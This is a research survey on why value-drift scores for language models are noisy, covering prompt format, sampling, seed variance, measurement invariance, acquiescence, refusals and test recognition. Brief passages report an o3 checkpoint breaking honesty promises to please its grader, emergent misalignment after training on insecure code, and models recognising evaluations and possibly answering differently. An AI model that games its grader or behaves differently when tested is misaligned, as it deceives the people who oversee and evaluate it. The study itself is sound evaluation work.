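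The team used two measures of instability. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the most probable answer changes. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far the whole distribution of answers moves:

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*)

*P* and *Q* are the two distributions, and *M* is their average. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here is the average of log₂(*P* ÷ *M*), weighted by *P*. The Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If a model's probabilities for two options change from 10 and 90 per cent to 40 and 60 per cent, the mismatch rate is unaffected because the second option is still more likely, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.09.

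Mid-sized models had high mismatch rates under all three methods, and larger models were steadier under each. Scoring the complete answer was the steadiest method on average. When the prompt style changed, it produced the smallest distribution distances for every model and the lowest mismatch rates for Bloomz, Falcon and Mistral. Some of its advantage in distance probably comes from the flattening described above, since flattened distributions tend to differ less from each other. Flattening explains the lower mismatch rates less easily, because they depend only on which option scores highest.

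Sampled text was steadier than the first-token method in the Llama and Qwen models when the order and labels of the options changed. It was not consistently steadier when the prompt style changed, although some earlier work had recommended it as more robust. Averaging over the three prompt styles did not remove the effects of order and labels. Models that were sensitive to prompt style were usually also sensitive to the option list. The correlation between the two mismatch rates was 0.90 for the first-token method, 0.65 for complete answers and 0.93 for sampled text.

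Some prompt changes affect a model's answers much less than others. Rupprecht and colleagues asked each of 62 questions 25 times per version of the prompt and counted how often a model gave exactly the same distribution of answers as it had with the original. Llama 3.3 70B did this on 82 per cent of questions after they added a sentence urging it not to refuse, and on 50 per cent after they reversed the options. For the smallest Llama model, the figures were 11 and 0 per cent. Swapping two letters in a word changed the answers less than replacing letters with wrong ones, and synonyms usually changed them less than paraphrases. An identical distribution is a strict standard, though. The smaller models also gave more varied answers when the prompt stayed the same, so some of their apparent sensitivity to format is sampling noise.

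### Value questions and factual questions

Most research on prompt sensitivity uses questions with correct answers, and its results may not carry over to questions about values. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. It tests Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models at temperature zero on three factual tests and three sets of questions about values or politics, including the World Values Survey. For each kind of prompt change, a question's consistency is the share of versions that produced its most common answer. If eight of ten versions get the same answer, the consistency is 0.8.

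| What changed | Factual questions | Value questions |
|---|---|---|
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Average consistency was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for value questions, but the figures for option order need caution. The paper describes converting substituted symbols back to their original letters, but it is less clear about whether the same was done for shuffled options on value questions. Without that conversion, a model that always chose the same text would seem to change its answer whenever the text moved to another letter. With four options and a full rotation, its consistency would be 0.25, not far below the reported 0.328. Leaving out option order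 gives averages of 0.91 and 0.86, so answers to value questions are still less consistent, but by less than the first averages suggest.

Uncertainty may explain much of the remaining gap. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) measured how confident models were in each option by showing the options one at a time, which removed the effect of order. Shuffling the full list then changed the answer more often when the model was less confident, and the answer mostly moved among the few options the model already ranked highest. A model may have one strong candidate when asked for the capital of France but two nearly tied ones when asked about euthanasia, and a small change in the prompt is then enough to switch its answer.

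The base models that Shen and colleagues tested fit this explanation. Most of them changed their leading answer more often than the chat models made from them, even though their answer distributions moved less. Their options had such similar probabilities that small shifts changed which one led.

### Reasoning and decoding

Libovický put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one condition the models gave only a number, and in the other they first wrote a step-by-step justification. He also compared greedy decoding, which is the same as temperature zero, with sampling at a temperature of 0.7. He then measured how far the answers were from those of people in several countries:

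MSD = (1 ÷ *K*) Σ (*m*ₖ − *h*ₖ)²

Here *K* is the number of questions, *m*ₖ is the model's answer to question *k* and *h*ₖ is the population's average answer, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. These were the distances from the American public:

| Model | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampled | Reasoning, greedy | Reasoning, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
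| Mistral | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

For comparison, the distance between the United States and Britain was 0.009, and between Germany and Iran 0.069. With reasoning, Mistral was about as close to Americans as some Western countries are to each other when its answers were sampled, but further away than Iran when it used greedy decoding.

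The square root of each figure gives a typical difference per question, 0.15 for the first Mistral setting and 0.43 for the second. The two sets of answers must therefore differ by at least 0.28, slightly more than Germany differs from Iran. This is partly because a greedy answer is a whole number on the survey's scale, while an average of many samples can fall between whole numbers, as human averages usually do. Even so, a researcher who switched from greedy decoding to sampling between checkpoints could easily mistake the result for a large change in values.

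Reasoning did not move the results in a consistent direction. It brought three models' sampled answers closer to those of Americans but moved EuroLLM's further away. Khan and colleagues saw similarly uneven effects when they asked models to compare cover letters written in different cultural styles. Requiring the models to give a rationale first shifted their average preference between long-term and short-term orientation by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, but shifted their preference about hierarchy by only 0.015.

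On factual questions, option order affects accuracy less when models are larger or reason before answering. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer to each of four positions in a large test of general knowledge and measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy. The gap was 15.3 points for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and 8.1 points for DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced these gaps to 5.1 and 1.5 points. Models trained to reason at length before answering showed almost no gap. But reasoning helped less outside English. With the same step-by-step prompt, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

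For values, the evidence is more mixed. Moore and colleagues found that most models below 34 billion parameters preferred certain option positions, but the larger ones did not. Their models were also fairly consistent between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a question. Ahnert and colleagues found that making a model reason before choosing an option slightly lowered agreement across option formats, from 0.74 to 0.69 in their largest models. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave personality questionnaires to 25 open models with up to 685 billion parameters. Changing the question order alone shifted the results considerably, and reasoning sometimes made them more variable. Even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale, or about 0.075 on a scale from 0 to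 1. That is enough to hide a small drift if the two checkpoints get their questions in different orders.

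## Random variation from sampling and from retraining

Even with the wording, option order and scoring rule fixed, a value score varies randomly because of both sampling and training. Collecting more answers reduces the variation from sampling, but only more training runs reduce the variation from training.

### Repeated answers

Suppose a checkpoint answers yes to a question with probability *p*. A researcher asks *K* times, each time in a fresh conversation, and uses the share of yes answers as an estimate of *p*. The variance of that estimate is:

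variance = *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *K*

Its square root, the standard deviation, is the typical size of the error. For *p* = 0.6:

| Answers (*K*) | Variance | Standard deviation | Chance that most answers are no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.22 | 32% |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.11 | 13% |

Halving the error takes four times as many answers. Averaging over questions also helps, because independent errors partly cancel. For 100 questions with *p* = 0.6, the typical error of the average is 4.9 points with one answer per question, 2.2 with five and 1.1 with 20. For the difference between two checkpoints, the errors are 6.9, 3.1 and 1.5 points. Bhatia and colleagues collected five replies to each of 50 questions per topic, so the typical sampling error in their drift magnitudes would be at most about 4.5 points. Their 38-point rise in neutrality on immigration is far larger than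 that, but their shifts of 1 or 2 points could be sampling error.

These errors apply to a fixed list of questions. If the list stands for a whole topic, the choice of questions adds variance of its own. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an average over *n* questions into two parts:

variance = (variance between questions + average variance within a question ÷ *K*) ÷ *n*

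In Miller's example, the probabilities for different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between questions is 1/12, and the average variance within a question is 1/6. Asking each question twice instead of once cuts the total variance by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, so after a handful of answers per question it is better to add questions.

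Researchers often estimate sampling noise by running a whole test several times and comparing the totals. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that measuring how the answers vary within each question and then combining the results is much more accurate. In a simulation with 100 questions and five answers to each, the estimate from the five totals had about 500 times the variance of the question-level estimate.

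Sampling noise can also differ between checkpoints. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, gave models the same 440 unsafe requests five times at temperature 0.7 and counted how many they fulfilled. The counts generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the models they came from. An error margin from the earlier checkpoint may therefore be too narrow for the later one.

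### What temperature zero hides

At temperature zero, the score depends only on which answer is most probable, so sampling noise seems to disappear. With two possible answers, one answer's probability can fall from 95 to 55 per cent without changing the model's answer, even though a fall from 51 to 49 per cent would reverse it.

Lowering the temperature may not reduce the total variance. In Miller's example, one sampled answer per question gives a variance of 1/12 between questions plus 1/6 within them, or 1/4 in total. At temperature zero, every probability above one half becomes 1 and every lower one becomes 0, which raises the variance between questions to 1/4. The total is unchanged, but sampling more answers per question can no longer reduce it. Wang's measurements on a test of reasoning about computer code show a similar pattern. Most of the noise came from variation within questions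 at a temperature of 0.8 and between questions at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

Temperature zero can also bias a score. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, their average is 2/3, but three quarters of them are above 1/2, so the score at temperature zero is 3/4. Fraser and colleagues found that their Llama models fulfilled more harmful requests on average at temperature 0.7 than at zero, while their Mistral models showed no clear difference. Temperature zero is therefore a poor way to reduce noise, though it is the right setting for studying a model that people will run at temperature zero.

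*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) points out that hosted models may give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, because providers process requests in batches and some models send text through different parts of the network. Fixing the random seed used for sampling doesn't solve the problem when measuring drift, because Wang notes that it only works on exactly the same model.

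### When probabilities can replace samples

If a model's first token is its answer, researchers can read the option probabilities directly instead of sampling answers. This removes sampling noise completely, as if they had asked the question infinitely many times. In Miller's example, it reduces the variance by the full two-thirds.

Reading the probability of yes directly does not work for a model that reasons before it answers, because that probability depends on the reasoning the model happened to write. Suppose half of its chains of reasoning lead to yes with a probability of 95 per cent and the other half lead to no with the same probability. A researcher who reads the probability after one chain will get 95 or 5 per cent, although the model says yes half of the time. With free text, there are too many possible replies to add up their probabilities, and providers of closed models may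 not reveal the probabilities. In these cases researchers have to sample answers. Miller advises choosing *K*, the number of samples per question, so that the remaining variance within questions is small compared with the variance between them.

### Why two training runs differ

During training, a model's weights change after each small batch of data. The random seed determines the order of the data, and a different first batch produces a slightly different model, which then changes in a different way on each later batch. With LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones, the seed also sets the starting values of some of the additional weights. In reinforcement learning, the model also learns from answers it samples during training. One run may happen to produce a supportive answer that earns a high reward, and so learn to give more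 answers like it, while another run never produces that answer.

Varying two of these sources together can add little to the variation from one alone. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports an experiment with groups of five small models. The standard deviation of their final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Varying both gave 0.0082, compared with about 0.0105 if the two effects were independent and additive. Five models allow only a rough estimate, but a single small disturbance of either kind seems to cause most of the variation. Fixing the data order but not the starting weights therefore probably helps little.

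Even two runs with the same seed can differ. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, repeatedly trained an AI agent to correct its mistakes on websites, using different seeds and different samples of training data. The seed accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variance in success. The rest came from the sample of data and from differences between runs with the same data and seed. On the hardest of three tasks, the sample of data accounted for 48 per cent. The experiment did not involve values, but it shows why researchers should specify whether a training recipe includes collecting new data in the same way. If it does, repeating the training on one fixed dataset will understate the variation.

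### How far retraining moves a score

The most direct evidence about values comes from Liu and colleagues, who repeated their experiments on party opinions with three seeds in all. They varied the data order, the LoRA starting values and the answers sampled during GRPO. For each of the eleven mixtures, they calculated the standard deviation of the agreement score across the seeds. They then combined the eleven results into a root mean square, an average that gives large values extra weight:

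| Training path | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.076 |

The scores usually varied least when DPO directly followed supervised fine-tuning. In Qwen and OLMo, but not Llama, adding GRPO instead of DPO increased the variation, perhaps because GRPO samples answers during training.

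A standard deviation of 0.042 means that two runs of the same recipe typically differ by about 6 points (√2 × 0.042). This is much smaller than the 46-point gap between the Llama models trained on 40 and 60 per cent Democratic answers, but larger than the average gaps between the distilled students.

Seed noise also affects safety scores. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned each of their models with five seeds on ordinary instructions that contained no safety questions. After four passes through one dataset, a small Llama model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of unsafe requests, depending on the seed. Some of this range probably comes from sampling, since the variation was greatest at a temperature of 0.7. But with 440 requests, sampling alone would give five identical models an expected range of at most about 5 percentage points. The fine-tuned models were much more harmful than the original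 in every case, so the direction of the change was clear despite the uncertainty about its size.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in their random seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent on a reasoning test. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured until then. They estimated that the variation from training was roughly twice the usual sampling error of ±3.4 points. Because the models answered at temperature zero, that sampling error comes from the choice of 1,000 test questions, not from variation between repeated answers.

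Other properties of the same three models hardly varied. All three reasoned in Greek, with a typical length of 132 to 152 words. But the share of replies without the requested answer line ranged from 3 to 41 per cent, which is enough to distort a value survey.

Larger models may vary less, but the evidence is mixed. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for programming, the standard deviation of accuracy across three seeds was about 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion parameters and at most about 0.5 for those with 32 billion. But the rate at which the larger models' programs ran out of time or memory had standard deviations of up to 3.3 points, so steady accuracy does not guarantee that a model's other behaviour is steady. The Greek models, which had 36 billion parameters, had a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

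*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) measured 32 cognitive biases, such as a preference for options with a guaranteed outcome, in models fine-tuned with three random seeds. The bias scores varied slightly more than scores on a knowledge test, and some biases were near zero with one seed but strong with another. Averaging the scores over the seeds partly recovered the bias pattern of the original developers' models, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.59.

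### Fluctuation between neighbouring checkpoints

Scores also fluctuate within a single training run. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal and Noise* that accuracy on a set of science questions varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters. A researcher who happened to compare a high checkpoint from one run with a low one from another could mistake the gap for an effect of the training data.

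The team also trained models of this size that differed only in their starting weights or data order. Tests whose scores varied more between these models also varied more between the final checkpoints of one run. The fluctuation between those checkpoints explained 82 per cent of the variation across tests in noise from starting weights, and 86 per cent for data order. Since developers save these checkpoints anyway, Heineman and colleagues use the fluctuation between them to estimate this noise without retraining.

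*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, warns against using this fluctuation to calculate how many training runs a study needs. Both positions are reasonable, because fluctuation can show which tests are noisy even if it is smaller than the difference between runs. Neighbouring checkpoints share almost all of their training, so their scores may stay close together even when another run would score differently. Heineman and colleagues' evidence also comes from pretraining and tests of ability, so the relationship may be weaker for value scores during post-training.

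Averaging several checkpoints reduces the fluctuation. Wang used 500 programming tasks to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. With one checkpoint from each run, the difference was 1.7 times its standard error, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Averaging five consecutive checkpoints raised the ratio to 3.5. For value drift, though, averaging over a long stretch of training can blur the change researchers want to find. An average over the first fifth of the WildChat training by Bhatia and colleagues, for example, would have hidden how soon neutrality on immigration rose.

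### Which claims need repeated training

Researchers can test a claim about particular checkpoints without repeating the training run. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) compared checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on documents about what the grader, the program that scores answers in training, rewards. A late checkpoint broke an explicit promise to be honest in 87 per cent of trials after fine-tuning on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task, and in 9 per cent after fine-tuning on documents in which it rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. With about 300 trials for each figure, sampling cannot explain such a large change. The results support the paper's conclusion that reinforcement learning can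 make models more inclined to please their grader. Researchers would need more runs to show that it usually does.

A significance test on a single training run does not settle whether the training recipe reliably produces an effect. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports three runs for each of two reward objectives, accuracy and faithful reasoning. In the three accuracy runs, the main behavioural effect was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. All three effects were statistically significant, even though the second had the opposite sign.

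Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure computer code to see whether they would behave worse in unrelated situations. They ran every experiment with two seeds and compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. Two models got significantly worse with both seeds, and three with only one. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap between the insecure-code and secure-code versions on a scale from 0 to 10 was 0.99 with one seed, which was not significant, and 2.06 with the other, which was. Both gaps are in the same direction, so the runs disagree less than the significance tests suggest. Still, a researcher who had run only one seed could have reported either that this model has the problem or that there was no good evidence for it, depending on the seed.

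Asking more questions cannot solve this problem, because a training seed affects many answers at once. If a run happens to produce a model that leans towards Democrats, it may do so on most of the questions, and the errors will not cancel. For an average over *R* training runs and a fixed list of questions, the variance is:

variance = (σ² + *s*²) ÷ *R*

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and *s* is the sampling error of one run's score. If σ = 4.2 points and there are 100 questions with *p* = 0.6, asking one model each question 20 times gives a typical error of 4.3 points. Asking three models each question five times reduces the error to 2.7 points and takes 1,500 answers instead of 2,000.

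Kirouane and Petrocheilos also give a formula for the number of runs needed to compare two recipes:

runs per recipe ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ ÷ Δ)²

Δ is the true difference between the recipes, and the two constants correspond to a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With Kirouane and Petrocheilos's σ of 4.4 points, detecting a difference of 6.3 points requires about 11 runs per recipe, and detecting a difference of 3.2 points requires about 40. *What Broke & Why* gives similar figures for a σ of 5 points, with 16 runs for a 5-point gain and about 99 for a 2-point gain. The estimate of σ may itself be poor. From their three runs, Kirouane and Petrocheilos could say only that σ probably lies between 2.3 and 27.7 points.

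### When retraining costs too much

Few teams can afford 40 runs, or even 11. If they have only one, they can limit their claim to the checkpoints they tested. A few repeats of the baseline recipe are the next best option, since every comparison with that recipe needs an estimate of its noise. Kirouane and Petrocheilos repeated their baseline late in the project and had to withdraw five conclusions. Teams can also repeat only the post-training stage they are studying, starting from the same checkpoint each time. This measures the noise from that stage but not from earlier ones.

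Estimating σ from smaller models takes less compute, but applying that estimate to a larger model assumes that σ is similar for both. Researchers can also spread their runs over different versions of an experiment. After measuring the seed noise, Kirouane and Petrocheilos still trusted one 6.9-point difference in accuracy between training methods, because they had estimated that difference from 15 separately trained models. Liu and colleagues similarly used eleven opinion mixtures. Seed noise could shift the score for one mixture, but it is unlikely to make the scores rise steadily with the Democratic share of the data.

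With only a few runs, it is best to publish every score, because the average may not be close to any of them. On the hardest task that Sahu and Pandey studied, ten runs seemed to fall into two groups, successes and failures, although the evidence for this was slightly short of the usual threshold. They estimated that a run had about a 30 per cent chance of failing. At that rate, a researcher who trains three models has a 34 per cent chance of seeing no failures.

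## When training changes how a model answers, not what it favours

If post-training changes how a model responds to a question format, the model's value score can change even when its values don't. Collecting more answers or adding more training runs can't remove this error, because the training itself causes it.

### Which biases cancel

Suppose a researcher collects so many answers that random error is negligible. Each checkpoint's score *S* is then its tendency *v* plus the instrument effect *b*:

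*S*₁ = *v*₁ + *b*₁ and *S*₂ = *v*₂ + *b*₂

*S*₂ − *S*₁ = (*v*₂ − *v*₁) + (*b*₂ − *b*₁)

The bias cancels if *b* is the same at both checkpoints, because the last bracket is then zero. Otherwise, the difference includes the full change in *b* from training.

Take a survey of yes-or-no questions that always lists yes first. If order had no influence, both checkpoints would say yes half of the time. But first place raises an option's probability by 5 points at the earlier checkpoint and by 20 points at the later one:

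| Version of the survey | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Apparent drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes first | 55% | 70% | +15 |
| Yes second | 45% | 30% | −15 |
| Average of both | 50% | 50% | 0 |

A researcher who used only the first version would report a 15-point rise in support. Another hundred thousand answers would narrow the confidence interval around 15 without moving it towards zero. Retraining would not help either if the recipe makes every model more inclined to choose the first option. This tendency can also hide real drift. If support had fallen by 15 points, the first version would have shown 55 per cent before and after training.

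### Measurement invariance and how to test it

Psychometricians faced this problem when they compared men with women, or speakers of different languages, on the same questionnaire. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the standard definition of measurement invariance:

*F*(*X* | *ξ*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ*)

Here *X* is the set of answers, *ξ* the underlying trait, *g* the group and *F* the distribution of answers. Two respondents with the same level of the trait should have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. For drift, the two groups are the two checkpoints. A common model of the answer to question *i* is:

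*X*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ*ξ* + *ε*ᵢ

The intercept *α* is the answer's baseline, the loading *λ* is how strongly the answer follows the trait, and *ε* is random error. A growing preference for the first option changes *α*. A model that starts giving the same answer to everything has a *λ* close to zero.

Invariance has three levels. Configural invariance means that the same questions belong to the same traits in both groups. Metric invariance adds equal loadings, and scalar invariance adds equal intercepts. Drift measurements compare group averages, which requires scalar invariance. Researchers usually test for it with confirmatory factor analysis. They fit a factor model with separate loadings and intercepts for each group, then make them equal across groups and check how much worse the fit gets. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025), a study of advice on saving water and energy,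 accepts the stricter model if none of three standard fit measures changes by more than 0.01.

Differential item functioning is a failure of invariance in a single question. One test gives that question its own parameters in one group and checks whether the fit improves more than chance would explain. *Two-sided receptivity to conversational AI agents in online dating* (2026) used this test and flagged two questions that worked differently in the English version of a bilingual survey. Another approach uses anchor questions, chosen because they seem to work alike in both groups, to put the groups on a common scale. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applied this approach to language models with 250 translated mathematics problems, 63 of them anchors. Depending on the language, 34 to 63 per cent of the other problems differed significantly in difficulty from their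 English versions.

All these tests need many respondents, and a checkpoint is only one. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, left out factor analysis because nobody knows what a proper sample of language models would be. Some researchers create a sample by having one model play many characters. This method can show whether a questionnaire works the same way for role-play at both checkpoints, but Jung and colleagues warn that the result may depend on the characters. Comparing single questions between checkpoints is easier, but it cannot distinguish a faulty question from a real change of view. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares Chinese and English answers to each question, but does not call the gaps differential item functioning because it has not adjusted for the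 underlying trait.

Researchers also disagree about how strictly to require invariance. Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers cannot assume it between models with different fine-tuning. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites researchers who find strict invariance too demanding, and notes that the human survey index it builds on fails the test across countries. A drift study can do without perfect invariance if it shows that the change in bias is small compared with the drift it reports. A 2-point change in bias would undermine a 3-point result but not a 38-point one.

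### Labels that pass for opinions

The clearest case of a changed answering habit comes from Liu and colleagues' experiments on party, education and religion. All their training prompts numbered the options. To find out what the models had learned from these prompts, they tested the trained models with the training format and four variants. For each format, they looked at the gap between the highest and lowest agreement scores across the eleven opinion mixtures. A wide gap means the training mixture had a large measured effect.

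Two variants reframed the question but kept the number labels and the order. One asked which statement was closer to the model's own view, and the other said that there was no right answer. In both, the range, which can be at most 1, stayed within 0.15 of the original. A third variant replaced the numbers with letters. This shrank the range by 0.04 to 0.19 after supervised fine-tuning alone, but by 0.31 to 0.60 on three of the longer training paths.

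The fourth variant reversed the order of the option texts but left the numbers in place, so number 1 stood beside the text that had been last. In most cases this reversed the effect of the mixture, so models trained on more Democratic answers gave fewer of them. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had learned preferences tied to the option labels.

A general tendency to choose high or low numbers cannot be the whole explanation. On the religion questions covered by the training, the first group's usual answer had the higher number 67 per cent of the time. A model that always chose the higher-numbered of the two groups' answers would therefore get an agreement score of 0.67, and one that always chose the lower would get 0.33. Some of the trained models scored 0.06, so they had evidently learned something about individual questions. But part of what they learned may have been which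 number to give, not which view to take. Rewording the questions would not detect this, because the same number stays correct when only the wording changes.

Further evidence came from questions without any value content. In the WinoGrande test, the model fills a gap in a sentence with one of two numbered words. The correct answer is number 1 on 51 per cent of the questions, but the models trained on opinions chose it on between 13 and 95 per cent. Pairs of models with the same training path but opposite religious leanings differed by up to 65 percentage points. On a general knowledge test with lettered options, the same models chose each letter about equally often, so the habit of favouring one option was mainly limited to numbered options.

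Ordinary chat models are sensitive to option order too. Liu and colleagues tested the five formats on three instruction-tuned models that had no extra training on opinions. Answers in the reversed format differed from those in the other formats on 47 to 51 per cent of questions. For each of the other four formats, the figure was 28 to 45 per cent. A single format is therefore a poor basis for comparing two such models, though these results do not show that post-training caused the sensitivity.

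### A tendency to agree

Swapping the options will not expose a model that agrees with whatever it reads, because it can find "agree" anywhere in the list. That requires statements with opposite meanings. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, give the examples "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second, while a habitual agreer accepts both. If *R*f is the average answer to the forward statements, *R*r the average answer to the reversed ones and *m* the midpoint of the scale, then:

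trait = *m* + ½(*R*f − *R*r)

bias = ½(*R*f + *R*r) − *m*

Suppose a checkpoint averages 3.4 on forward statements and 2.6 on reversed ones, on a five-point scale. Its trait score is 3.4 and its bias is zero. A later checkpoint averages 4.0 and 3.2. A survey with only forward statements would show a rise of 0.6, but the trait score is still 3.4 and the whole rise comes from bias.

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 chat models a personality questionnaire with 300 statements. Depending on the trait, the two averages correlate at −0.69 to −0.82 in people, but at +0.61 to +0.81 in the models. They attribute 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models to bias, compared with 9 to 16 per cent between people. Proprietary models had less bias than open ones, but still more than the average person.

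High internal consistency, usually a sign of a good questionnaire, did not rule out response bias. Across 29 personality and risk measures, the models looked most consistent on measures with few or no reversed statements, where a steady bias shifts the item scores in the same direction. The study compared different models, not checkpoints of one model, so it does not measure how much the bias changes during training. But the bias differed so much between models that researchers have little reason to assume it stays fixed from one checkpoint to the next.

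Lin writes that training on human feedback can teach a model to agree and to give socially desirable answers. Meyer and colleagues found biases in both directions, which does not fit a general push towards agreement. Sühr and colleagues point out that when statements are balanced, a model that gives the same answer to all of them scores in the middle of the scale. If training makes a model less responsive to content, its trait score will therefore move towards the midpoint, which looks like moderation. Reporting the bias next to the trait score makes this easier to spot.

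Reversing some statements does not remove a preference for answers that make a good impression, because the desirable answer moves the trait score in the same direction however the statement is worded. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured this preference by giving models the same questionnaire twice, asking once for honest answers and once for answers that would make the best possible impression. They divided the average shift between the two by its standard deviation across 50 invented characters, and found large shifts on rating scales in all nine models. Repeating this comparison at two checkpoints would give a rough idea of how much apparent drift a stronger preference for such answers could produce.

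### Refusals and neutral answers

A model that refuses more often can seem to change its mind. Suppose an earlier checkpoint supports a policy on 50 of 100 questions and opposes it on the other 50. The later checkpoint refuses to answer 30 of the questions on which it used to be opposed, and answers the rest as before. The drift then depends on the scoring rule:

| Treatment of refusals | Earlier support | Later support | Apparent drift |
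|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 50% | 71% | +21 |
| Count them as halfway | 50% | 65% | +15 |
| Use only the 70 questions answered both times | 71% | 71% | 0 |

The third rule gives the right answer about the stances that the model still states, but it says nothing about the other 30 questions.

This matters more because models don't refuse at random. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), a study of the 2024 American presidential election, Claude 3 Haiku declined to predict opinions of Kamala Harris but not of Donald Trump. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put Swiss referendum questions to models in several languages. Gemini refused 98 per cent of short German prompts but 13 per cent of German prompts with full background information. Mistral refused 42 per cent of short prompts in Romansh, which inflated its share of yes votes. These differences were between prompts,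 not checkpoints. But training can change refusals too, since many of the neutral examples in WildChat, the dataset that made a Llama model much more neutral on immigration, were refusals.

### From base model to trained model

The change between a base model and its first fine-tuned version is the hardest to measure, because fine-tuning also teaches the model how to answer multiple-choice questions. Liu and colleagues' base models, for example, nearly always chose the first option. If that option were the supportive one on 70 of 100 questions, such a model would seem about 70 per cent supportive. After fine-tuning on perfectly balanced opinions, it might score 50 per cent. The 20-point drop would look like a change of opinion, even though the first score reflected only the order of the options.

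A better starting point is a copy of the base model that has learned the answer format from balanced data. Most checkpoints that Liu and colleagues trained this way had agreement scores close to 0.5 before the final stage of training. Kaplan's comparison with a version trained only on correct medical answers follows the same logic, but neither design can show what the base model itself favoured.

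### Recognising a test

A model may also answer differently because it recognises that somebody is testing it, and training can make recognition more common. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, followed two sizes of the open model OLMo 3 through its training stages. At each stage they collected 3,000 replies to prompts from an honesty test, and GPT-5.4 judged whether a reply showed any sign that the model knew about the test. These are the percentages that did:

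| Model | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 6.1 |

Most of the signs that the trained checkpoints recognized the test were weak or ambiguous. If 3 per cent more replies reacted to the test and all of them switched sides, a value score would move by 3 points. That is small compared with the largest shifts from fine-tuning, but similar to some of those from preference optimization. The effect could be larger if models also recognize the test without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues could tell test prompts from ordinary ones by the models' internal activations, but this signal had little connection with what the models wrote. They also cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model too often mentioned that it was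 being tested.

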